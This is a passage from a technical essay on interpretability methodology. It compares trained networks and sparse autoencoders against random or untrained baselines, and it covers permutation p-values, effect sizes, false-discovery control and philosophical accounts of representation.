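| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

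*Variance explained* is 1 if the autoencoder rebuilds the activation vectors perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always giving their average. The probes predict a property of the text, such as its topic or language, from either the single most relevant latent or the five most relevant. Random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latents' values for one city with those for another. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as the language of Paris. The score averages the edit's success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

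The soft-frozen version comes close to full training on rebuilding and matches it on editing, while the strictly frozen versions fall well behind on both. The paper's abstract reports that random baselines match full training on probing (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing (0.73 against 0.72), but no single version achieved both scores. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen version.

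An edit that changes nothing would get an editing score of about 0.5, because it would fail completely at changing the chosen fact but succeed completely at leaving the others alone. The fully trained autoencoder scored only 0.51 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 in layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The frozen versions did about as well in those layers, but only because full training achieved hardly anything either. In layer 12, where full training reached 0.72, the frozen decoder clearly failed, scoring 0.55.

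The soft-frozen and fully trained autoencoders also had similar average scores for automatic labels, at 0.88 and 0.90. This is not very surprising, because a label describes the inputs that activate a latent, the encoder determines which inputs those are, and the soft-frozen version has a fully trained encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. Some of these still had labels for quite abstract themes, perhaps because even a random direction through a trained activation space can pick out related texts, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT.

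### How random is a soft-frozen latent?

The limit of 0.8 leaves considerable room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. If r is a latent's random starting direction, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Both r and u have length 1, and so does d, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Up to 0.6 of the final direction can therefore be learned.

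Korznikov and colleagues calculate a less than 1 in 10³¹⁵ chance that a given feature lies within the permitted angle of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They conclude that a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't line up with a real feature. This is true of close alignment, but a latent can still partly align with a feature. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given feature, and a soft-frozen latent can turn until that cosine is about 0.6.

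The team also tried tighter limits. The bottom row of this table shows the strictly frozen decoder, with its directions drawn the same way as the others.

| Lowest cosine allowed | Largest turn | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
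| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0° | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues take the stability of scores between 0.80 and 0.95 as evidence that the probing and editing measures are insensitive to learned directions. The frozen row supports this only for probing. For rebuilding and editing, the largest drop comes when the last 18 degrees of turn are removed. Small turns across tens of thousands of latents evidently matter a great deal, so the soft-frozen decoder is better understood as a lightly trained autoencoder than as a random one.

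The frozen decoder in the earlier table reconstructed activations better, scoring 0.57 instead of 0.43, because the team drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. Such random directions already favour the parts of the activation space that the language model uses most. When the team applied the same method to another type of autoencoder on Llama-3-8B, the autoencoder explained none of the variance and left the probe at 0.5. Beating a baseline that failed to train means little, so researchers also need to check that the null model works.

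Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that latents may be meaningful as groups rather than singly. They reply that full training has only a modest advantage even when the probe can use five latents. In layer 12, however, the advantage over every frozen version is larger with five latents than with one. Over the soft-frozen decoder, it grows from 0.06 to 0.13. Their own results therefore give the objection some support, although it does little to justify labelling and editing latents one at a time. They present the study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a case against using them.

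### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

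In the more realistic setting, some features were much more common than others. The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth type, TopK, allows a fixed number of active latents for each input and recovered 43%.

The low figures look less damaging given how often each feature occurs. The most common features were active in about 6% of the inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. With this spread, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity. The autoencoders recovered almost only common features, so they found much of what was usually active in the data. They would still miss a rare feature, which may be the one a safety researcher is looking for.

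The simpler setting, where all features were equally common, gives stronger evidence. Three of the autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance there but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them found only 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, some will point roughly towards any given vector, and a sum of 20 well-chosen ones can come fairly close to it even if they are not the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

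TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in this setting, so the failure depends on the type of autoencoder. It also did best on SynthSAEBench, another artificial test where features tend to occur together. But on Gemma-2-2B, the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other types. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models, but the frozen comparison can't establish that, because nobody can count how many of Gemma's true features any version recovered.

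### Agreement between seeds

Another check is to retrain the autoencoder from different random weights. If its latents reflect the language model's features, a second run should find most of them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents in each pair of autoencoders one-to-one to maximise average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

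Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents across seeds, while those with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical Pythia autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight.

Agreement fell when the autoencoders had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. Older designs that penalise activity agreed more than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders had found more than 90% of latents in common. Low agreement therefore depends partly on the autoencoder and can't by itself show that the language model lacks definite features.

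Shared latents had better labels on average, but some unshared latents also had very good ones. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on detection. The most similar latent in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up the activation space, rather than a complete list of the model's features.

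The shared latents are also evidence of how far training turns a latent. Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because, after 5 to 10% of training, most directions in one of their autoencoders were still close to their random starts, although reconstruction had nearly stopped improving. Two random directions in hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, so two latents that both turned towards the same feature as far as the 0.8 limit allows would have a cosine similarity of only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. To reach 0.7, each would have to turn by about 57 degrees. The 42% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in both Pythia autoencoders had therefore probably moved far from their starts. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 500 million in the frozen experiments, so longer training may explain much of the difference.

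The check works only if the seeds differ. Another team had matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using autoencoders from a public collection, and reported good agreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that every autoencoder in it had started from the same seed, which probably explains some of the agreement.

Agreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds can't replace an untrained language model as a baseline either. Paulo and Belrose used only trained language models. Autoencoders trained on an untrained model might also agree, because they would all receive the same token vectors and could find the same latents for single tokens.

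## Measuring how far a finding exceeds the baseline

Once researchers have chosen a null model, they have to decide how far above it a trained network must score. One untrained network isn't enough, because the score varies with the random weights. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on a trained network and 76% accurate on an untrained one. If other untrained networks score between 75% and 77%, training probably explains the difference. If they score between 68% and 84%, the difference could easily be due to the random weights.

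### The Monte Carlo test

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher first chooses a *test statistic*, a number that measures how well the analysis succeeded, such as a probe's accuracy. They then run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B networks drawn at random from the null model, training a new probe each time. If b of the null networks score at least as high as the trained one, the *p-value* is

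p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The p-value is the trained network's rank among all B + 1 networks, divided by B + 1, where B is the number of null networks. If training made no difference to the statistic, every rank would be equally likely, so the trained network would come first out of 21 with probability 1/21. The smallest possible p is therefore 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is 0.05 or less.

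Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the formula adds 1 to both numbers. A researcher who used b/B with 20 null networks would get 0.05 or less whenever b was 0 or 1. That happens by chance in 2 of 21 cases, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate of false alarms. The mistake is worse with many tests, as in Phipson and Smyth's example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws for each. Even if no gene had an effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, which would stay zero after any correction for the number of tests. The same would happen with 30,000 latents.

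*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact if no draw repeats another draw or the original arrangement. Freshly drawn weights practically never repeat, but shuffles of a short list of labels sometimes do. The formula then gives a p-value that is slightly too high, which is safer than one that is too low.

The number of draws also matters. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* points out that 19, 99 or 999 draws give a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. Adding a twentieth null network therefore doesn't make significance easier to reach, since the trained network still has to score higher than all of them. More draws do make the p-value more precise. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of protein structures that uses the same formula, calculates that estimating a p-value near 0.05 with a standard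 error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 draws. With 20 draws, the standard error is about 0.05, as large as the threshold. Few researchers would have enough compute for 1,900 draws if each one meant training a new sparse autoencoder.

The test accounts only for variation in the random weights. All the networks receive the same texts, so a low p-value doesn't show that the trained network would also outscore the untrained ones on other texts.

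### Why the size of the difference matters

A p-value from this test depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure how far the trained network's score exceeds the others. If 20 untrained networks score between 70% and 74%, a trained network gets a p-value of 0.048 whether it scores 75% or 99%. Researchers therefore also need to report the *effect size*. In its simplest form, this is the trained network's score minus the average score of the untrained networks. Researchers often divide this difference by the standard deviation of the untrained networks' scores, which gives a *z-score*.

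A large effect can also come with a high p-value. Arandjelović and Zisserman found units for ten classes of action in the image part of their trained network and for one class in the untrained network. With only one untrained network to compare against, p can't be lower than 0.5, however large the difference.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B, training it further on a narrower task. To see what changed inside it, they mapped which latents in one layer tend to be active together with which latents in a later layer, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two maps is the share of pairs that appear in only one of them. Four fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, but each was about 0.06 from the original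 model. On average, the original was 17.8 standard deviations further from the fine-tuned models than they were from each other. Yet Chen and colleagues prove that four runs can't give a p-value below 1/5 in this kind of comparison, because if fine-tuning changed the model no more than rerunning it does, any of the five models could equally have been the odd one out. Having six distances between the runs doesn't lower this limit, because they all come from the same four runs.

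Z-scores can mislead too, because even a trivial difference gives an enormous z-score if the null scores hardly vary. Chen and colleagues withdrew a z-score of −30.7 for this reason. They now calculate a z-score for a measure only if its standard deviation between runs is larger than 0.0001, the precision to which they report it. A reader who knows the raw difference can spot this problem without such a rule.

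Additional trained networks can provide more evidence than additional null networks. Chen and colleagues compared four runs of their first fine-tuning method with four runs of another, and the two sets of distances from the original model did not overlap. If the methods had the same effect, this would happen by luck at most 2 times in 70, or 2.9%. If a researcher predicts that four trained networks will all score higher than four untrained ones, the chance of being right by luck is 1 in 70. These eight networks give a lower p-value than one trained network and 20 untrained ones. They also test whether training has the effect reliably, which one trained network can't do. The clustering study by Filan and colleagues provides even stronger evidence, because each of its five ordinary fully connected networks beat 50 shuffles of its own weights. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in 51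 for one network and about 1 in 345 million for all five, provided that the networks are independent.

An average difference can point in the wrong direction if the null model differs from the trained network in some other respect. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied reasonable choices in the analysis of *circuits*, sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, and counted how often two versions of the analysis led to different claims. The claims differed for 73% of pairs with the circuits that the analysis found, and for 68% with random sets of connections of the same sizes. The real circuits seemed less stable because random sets of 1,000 or more connections touched every component of the model and so always led to the same claim. When the comparison was restricted to circuits of equal size, the claims differed for 27% of pairs with real circuits and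 42% with random ones. Latents could cause a similar problem if those of an untrained network are active more often than those of a trained one, in which case researchers should compare latents that are active about equally often.

### Probes on BERT and Pythia

Méloux and colleagues applied their test to three probing tasks. In each, they trained the probe ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the examples for testing.

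The first was the film-review task, in which every layer of BERT did better than guessing but none was distinguishable from the random copies. The probe received the average activation vector of each sentence. Averaging may have helped the random copies, because the average still contains some information about the individual words, and words such as "wonderful" and "boring" reveal a lot about sentiment.

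To claim that training made no difference, researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any difference that matters. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, the model became more accurate at its task, but its map of latents was no further from the original than reruns were from each other. They describe this as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

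The second was the part-of-speech task, which used 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than the random copies. Earlier studies had also found the best part-of-speech accuracy in the middle layers, so this result is less likely to be a false positive.

Testing every layer still increases the risk of false alarms. BERT has 12 layers, and 12 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 100 random copies, the smallest corrected value would be 0.12, so no layer could be significant. Reaching 0.05 would take 239 copies. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random copy requires fewer copies, because it is only one test.

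For the third task, the team used an earlier dataset of place names from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They averaged Pythia-160m's activations over the tokens of each name and trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that its predictions account for. In this experiment, the null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them.

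The probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone, which fell to about 0.38 after the last randomised layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the randomised ones early in the network and clearly higher near the end, where the z-score was about 25.

Much of the geographical information was therefore already in the embeddings, which had learned it during training. Someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with all of it. Even the comparison with randomised layers doesn't show how much the trained layers added, because random layers lose information. If the last trained layer had scored 0.45, it would have beaten the random copies by 0.07 without improving on the embeddings. Researchers can claim that the layers added geographical information in a form that a linear probe can read only if the last layer also beats the embeddings.

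### 780 labelled units out of 1,000

The same test works for labels. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 hidden units in a trained network, and 780 of the labels reach a detection score of 0.7. In each of 20 untrained networks, between 660 and 740 labels reach that score, with an average of 700. No untrained network reaches 780, so p is 1/21, or 0.048. The effect size is 80 labels above the untrained average, or 8 percentage points.

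The researcher drew 20 networks at random, not 20,000 independent units, so each network counts as one trial when calculating the p-value. Units in the same network share their inputs and the weights of earlier layers, so they tend to pass or fail together. The counts in the example show signs of this, since they span 80, whereas 20 counts of independent units would typically span about 54. Treating every unit as a separate trial would make the p-value too small. If each unit in an untrained network independently had a 70% chance of passing, the standard deviation of the count would be about 14.5. A count of 780 would then be 5.5 standard deviations above average, which would happen by luck less than once in ten million networks.

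The test supports the claim that more units pass in this trained network than in untrained networks, but it doesn't identify which of the 780 passing units training shaped. Suppose that before training, 700 units in this network passed and 300 failed. Training may have left all 700 passing and added 80 more, or it may have made all 300 failing units pass while 220 of the others stopped passing. Either way, 780 units pass after training, so the number that training turned from failing to passing could be anything from 80 to 300.

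A unit that gets a passing label both before and after training may still have changed what it responds to. For example, it could have responded to legal terms before training and to apologies afterwards, with equally good labels. The researcher can check this by comparing each unit's label in the trained network with the same unit's label at its initial weights. Other random networks can't be used for this comparison, because the twelfth unit in one network doesn't correspond to the twelfth unit in another. The check is harder for latents, because the researcher trains a separate autoencoder on each network and the latents in one have no fixed counterparts in the other. Working out how much a passing label should change the odds that a particular unit was learned requires a separate calculation.

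### The best of many units

Researchers often search a network for the unit that best matches some property and report only that unit. Suppose they have 300 texts, some of them legal, and 1,000 units whose activations have nothing to do with law. The units' correlations with the "legal" label will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√300, or 0.058. The largest of 1,000 independent values is typically 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best unit will have a correlation of about 0.19. If they tested this unit as though they had chosen it in advance, they would get a p-value of about 0.001.

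The table shows the largest correlation to expect by chance for other numbers of texts and units.

| Texts | 1,000 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 30,000 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

Adding texts helps a lot, and adding units does fairly little harm. Another solution is to choose the unit using one set of texts and measure its correlation on another, where an unrelated unit will usually score close to zero.

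Neither solution removes structure that random weights pass on from the input. A unit in an untrained network may have a large weight for "plaintiff" by chance, and it will correlate with legal texts no matter how many the researcher collects. The researcher should therefore compare the best unit in the trained network with the best unit in each untrained network. Suppose the best trained unit has a correlation of 0.42, and the best units in 20 untrained networks have correlations between 0.28 and 0.39. Then p is 1/21, or 0.048. If two of the untrained networks had a unit at 0.42 or above, p would be 3/21, or 0.14.

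The researcher has to run the same search in every network. If they try 12 layers and 50 properties in the trained network, but only the highest-scoring layer and property in the untrained ones, the trained network has many more chances to produce a high score.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a comparison of this kind with a different null model. They asked Qwen3-1.7B open-ended questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They looked for latents that were more active in open-ended answers that used philosophical vocabulary than in practical answers. Among about 32,000 latents, the largest difference in average activation was 31.55. They shuffled the answers between the two groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maximums averaged 1.43 and none reached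 31.55, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

Searching through 32,000 latents therefore can't explain the difference. But every shuffle used the trained model, so the shuffles don't show whether training produced the difference. Running the recorded answers through an untrained Qwen would test that. The p-value applies only to the latent with the largest difference, which isn't the one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked first with their main score. To make the same claim about another latent, a researcher has to compare that latent's difference with the 200 maximums.

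### Controlling the share of false findings

Comparing every unit with the null maximums limits the *family-wise error rate*, the chance of reporting even one false finding. This suits a claim about a single remarkable unit but is very strict for a researcher who wants a list of promising units and can tolerate a few mistakes. That researcher can instead limit the *false-discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. At a rate of 10%, a list of 100 units would contain ten false ones on average.

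The usual way to control the false-discovery rate is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with iq/m, where q is the false-discovery rate they are willing to accept. They find the last p-value within its limit and report that finding and all those before it. Suppose five units have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. With q at 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the researcher reports the first three units. Under the Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.01 for every unit, and the researcher would report only the first.

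*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) applied this procedure to 153 tests on models of gene activity, and listed effect sizes beside the p-values. One comparison with shuffled data had a large effect of 1.58 standard deviations, but a p-value of 0.068 before correction and 0.124 after. A reader who saw only the p-value might have concluded that the effect was small.

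The procedure needs a p-value for every unit, and a small number of null networks can't produce very small p-values. With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048. If there are 1,000 units and q is 5%, that value is within the procedure's limit only from the 953rd position onwards, so the researcher could report nothing unless at least 953 units had it. With 100 null networks, at least 199 units would need the smallest possible p-value. Pooling the units of all the null networks would allow much smaller p-values, but it assumes that any unit in an untrained network is a fair comparison for any unit in the trained one.

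Whether a finding counts as false also depends on the null model. If the p-values come from comparing each unit with chance, a unit that was already selective before training counts as a true finding. A list of selective units can therefore have a false-discovery rate of 5% even if training produced none of their selectivity.

### What to report

Readers need five pieces of information to judge a comparison with untrained networks. The table gives them for the hypothetical labelling study.

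| What to report | In the 780-unit example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | New initial weights, with the same design and texts | It determines which claim the comparison can support |
| Number of draws | 20 | It limits p to 0.048 or more |
| Seeds | One for the trained network and 20 for the untrained ones | A single training run can't show that training reliably has this effect |
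| Spread | An average of 700 and a range of 660–740 | It shows whether a lead of 80 units is large |
| Measure fixed in advance | Number of labels with a detection score of at least 0.7 | A threshold chosen afterwards can exaggerate the lead |

The spread of the trained network's results matters as well as the spread of the null scores. Chen and colleagues tested the latents whose connections fine-tuning had changed. On average, these latents mattered 12 times as much as matched random latents, but the median was only 3.5 times, so a few large effects must account for much of the average.

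Hardware can also affect the result. Chen and colleagues found that rebuilding one of their maps on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as rerunning the fine-tuning with a new seed. They had earlier counted how many of four runs were further from the original model than from one another. The count rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as fine-tuning went on, which looked like a steady effect of training. When they rebuilt all the maps on one type of processor, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. Researchers should therefore run the trained and null networks on the same hardware.

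Fixing the measure in advance also prevents researchers from reporting only the results that suit them. Chen and colleagues registered a test of whether the changed latents had a role specific to one stage of training, and ran it at three settings. The effect was in the wrong direction at two of them, and the third failed a quality check that they had also set beforehand. They therefore claim that fine-tuning changed the structure of the map, but not that it changed how the model works.

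## Whether a finding shared with an untrained network is spurious

A statistical test can show that a trained network scores no higher than untrained ones, but researchers still have to decide what that means for the original finding. The argument for discounting it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A researcher offers the finding as something the network learned.
2. The same analysis produces the same finding for a network that has learned nothing.
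3. So the analysis is not evidence that the network learned it.

A finding that also appears in an untrained network is not evidence that the trained network has learned the feature in question, but the network may still have learned it. In the same way, a medical test that comes out positive for everyone is no evidence of illness, though some of the people who take it may be ill.

Heap and colleagues argue only that good label scores don't prove learning by themselves and that researchers should routinely run randomised baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and asks researchers to treat every explanation of a network as a statistical inference, with stated null models, uncertainty and scope. Yet it calls correcting such false findings "a low bar", because the baseline mainly catches a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim, as when they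 show that a probe can read a property off the activations but report that the network computes it. A finding can be stronger in the trained network than in every random one and still have several incompatible explanations that fit equally well.

A "legal" unit in an untrained network really does respond to legal sentences, including new ones, so neither version makes the finding spurious in the way the dead salmon's brain activity was. The only mistake would be to attribute that response to training.

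### Claims that survive the baseline

The first premise is false when the claim is only that information is present. Suppose a company wants to sort messages by topic, using the activations of a language model that it already runs. If a probe gets 90% of the topics right, the company can use it whether or not training helped. Getting 88% with an untrained model would show that the task doesn't need a trained one, but it wouldn't make the first probe less accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly warns against concluding that layers of BERT lack information about parts of speech because they did not beat the random copies.

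However, researchers usually label units to find out what a network has learned, and rarely just to show that a text's topic can be recovered from a network that has processed it. The first premise is therefore true of most labelling studies.

The second premise is hard to establish, because two networks can get the same score without sharing the same findings. Each could have 700 well-labelled units out of 1,000 without a single label in common. In the Pythia experiments, latents in the trained models' later layers were much less tied to single tokens than the randomised models' latents, despite similar average label scores. Heap and colleagues also note that the randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and that the gap between randomised and trained versions narrowed for larger models.

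The baseline therefore undermines the inference from "most latents have good labels" to "the autoencoder found what the model learned". It weakens a specific finding, such as a latent for words about death and mourning, much less, unless untrained models also have such latents. A researcher can often save a finding by describing it more precisely, but needs to choose the description before looking at the untrained network, because otherwise they can always find some detail that network lacks.

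### What random layers can compute

Heap and colleagues concede that a random network, though it has learned nothing, still performs a basic computation on its input, such as preserving or amplifying sparse structure, and that an autoencoder might describe this computation faithfully. The autoencoder's latents would then be accurate, even though the network they describe is uninteresting.

Random layers can also take part in more interesting computations. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the layers of small transformers at their random starting weights and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. They tried four tasks:

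- adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 199
- finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the input
- adding two ten-digit numbers
- deciding whether a string of up to 60 brackets is balanced

The table gives the median accuracy on new examples over ten random starts. The width is the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
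|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Finding a value | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas attribute the success of the wide networks to *subspace selection*. The trained embeddings steer the activations into a small part of activation space, where the random layers already compute what the task needs. This works only for computations that need few dimensions. When they trained embeddings to make random layers imitate another transformer, the error rose sharply as that transformer's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32.

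Networks with random layers also did badly on tasks that require storing a lot of information. One memorised 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained network. This was partly because it had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored much less per trainable weight (0.41 bits against 2.88). On simple children's stories, a network with random layers and a width of 512 predicted text about as well as a fully trained one with a width of 32. The stories written by the network with random layers were largely grammatical but made little sense.

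Some of these networks contained structures that researchers had described in fully trained ones. On the value-finding task, the random layers had attention patterns similar to *induction heads*, which look up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. On the remainder task, the number embeddings formed a circle. The circle was learned, since training set the embeddings. The attention patterns are harder to classify as learned or not, because they come from random weights acting on learned embeddings.

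These networks were partly trained, and their accuracy depended on that training. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy on new remainder problems was 0.4%, about the same as guessing. The step-0 Pythia models had random embeddings and random layers, so nothing suggests that they were running algorithms of this kind.

It is not yet known whether ordinary training builds on what random layers can already do. Zhong and Andreas say that the mechanisms they found might gradually develop into those of a fully trained network, or that full training might produce entirely different ones. If the mechanisms do develop gradually, a feature that a trained network shares with its untrained version could be the starting point of a real mechanism, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it as an artefact.

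The legal unit in the small network was the same before training, yet the trained network needs it to recognise legal sentences. This shows that a trained network can use a feature it had before training, so a match with the untrained network is not evidence that the feature is unused.

### How much a passing label is worth

The argument so far treats evidence as all or nothing, but a passing label usually provides some evidence of learning. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Say that training *shaped* a unit if it made the unit respond to what its label describes. Let s be the share of shaped units that pass a labelling test and u the share of other units that pass. When a unit passes, the odds that training shaped it change by a factor of s/u:

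odds after = odds before × s/u.

If 70% of the untrained networks' units pass, we estimate u as 0.70. Since s can't be more than 1, a pass multiplies the odds that training shaped the unit by at most 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Someone who started with even odds should therefore be at most 59% confident that training shaped it. The next table gives the highest justified confidence for other starting points and pass rates.

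| Untrained units that pass | Largest multiplier | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.43 | 14% | 59% | 93% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

With a pass rate of 70%, a researcher's final confidence depends almost entirely on their initial confidence. For example, a researcher who starts out 90% confident ends up 93% confident.

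These figures are upper limits. In the example where 780 of 1,000 trained units passed, suppose that training shaped half of the units and the other half passed at the untrained rate of 70%. Then 86% of the shaped units must have passed, which gives a multiplier of 1.23 and a confidence of 55% that training shaped a unit that passed. If only 60% of shaped units passed, perhaps because abstract features are harder to label than single tokens, a pass would be evidence against learning and would lower the confidence from 50% to 46%.

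The calculation assumes that units that training did not shape pass as often as units in untrained networks, but their true pass rate could be higher or lower. Training might leave units that were already useful, like the legal unit, unchanged. The unshaped units would then pass more than 70% of the time, and a pass would be even weaker evidence that training shaped a unit. If training mainly reworked units that already had clear labels, u would be below 0.70 and the multiplier could exceed 1.43.

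A more demanding test, which requires high token entropy as well as a good label, can provide much stronger evidence. In the small Pythia sample, none of the 48 latents from randomised models met both conditions. With so few latents, the true rate could still be about 6%, which would limit the multiplier to about 17. Researchers would need to repeat the test on new latents, with thresholds fixed in advance, before relying on such a figure.

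### Whether an untrained network's clusters have content

This leaves open whether a cluster in an untrained network represents anything. On the simplest view, a cluster represents whatever it correlates with. Shea says that one property carries *correlational information* about another if its presence changes the other's probability. An untrained network's hidden units meet this condition when they receive structured input, so on this view they represent something without any training.

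If correlation were enough for representation, every cluster would represent too many things, because each correlates with many. Misrepresentation would also be impossible, because a cluster that usually goes with legal sentences still raises the probability of "legal" when a sports sentence falls in it. Shea writes that all sides agree correlation alone is not enough, although they disagree about what else is needed. A researcher who uses "represents" to mean only that a probe can recover a property uses the word in a weaker sense than these philosophers do.

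On Shea's own theory, what a cluster represents depends on which correlation explains why training shaped the network as it did. The cluster of legal sentences in the small network therefore represented nothing before training. Training then changed the output weights because the cluster correlates with legal sentences, so the cluster came to represent them, although its position and members stayed the same.

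If Shea is right, finding the same cluster in an untrained network doesn't count against the claim that the trained network represents legal sentences. But the cluster alone isn't sufficient evidence for that claim, because the trained network differs from the untrained one in how it came to use the cluster. By the same reasoning, activations in Zhong and Andreas's random layers could have representational content, since training adjusted the embeddings according to what those layers did with them.

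Evolution can also supply such a history. Shea discusses newborns who, half an hour after birth, prefer to look at moving patterns arranged like a face. They have not learned this preference, but evolution plausibly produced it because it helps babies learn about faces. On Shea's theory, the state behind the preference plausibly represents faces from birth. On Fodor's theory, it represents at most a certain arrangement of blobs. A newborn does not represent any particular person on either theory, because that requires learning.

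Random weights have no such history, but a network's design might. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021) points out that engineers build useful assumptions into networks by hand, such as the assumption in convolutional networks that an object can appear anywhere in an image. He connects a network's representations to what it was trained to do and what people designed it to do. If design can give a network a function, structure that comes from the architecture might represent something before training. Shea does not draw this conclusion, and a design that suits images in general does not seem specific enough to make one cluster stand for faces.

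Shea's view is also a problem for labelling single units, whether or not the network has been trained. In one version of Laakso and Cottrell's colour network, 96 input units encoded each colour sample as twelve eight-digit binary numbers. Each unit carried one digit, which means something only as part of its number. A researcher could label a unit by the colours that activate it, but on Shea's account only the pattern over all the digits represents anything.

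### Intervention tests on random networks

The untrained baseline can't show whether a network uses a feature, so researchers might prefer to skip it and intervene on the feature directly. If changing the feature changes the output as predicted, the network appears to use it, regardless of what the baseline shows.

Simple interventions can miss features that a network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two hidden units each copy an input X, which is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 changes nothing because the other still carries X, so someone who removes the units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Setting a unit to 1 when X is 0 does change the output. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose such backups.

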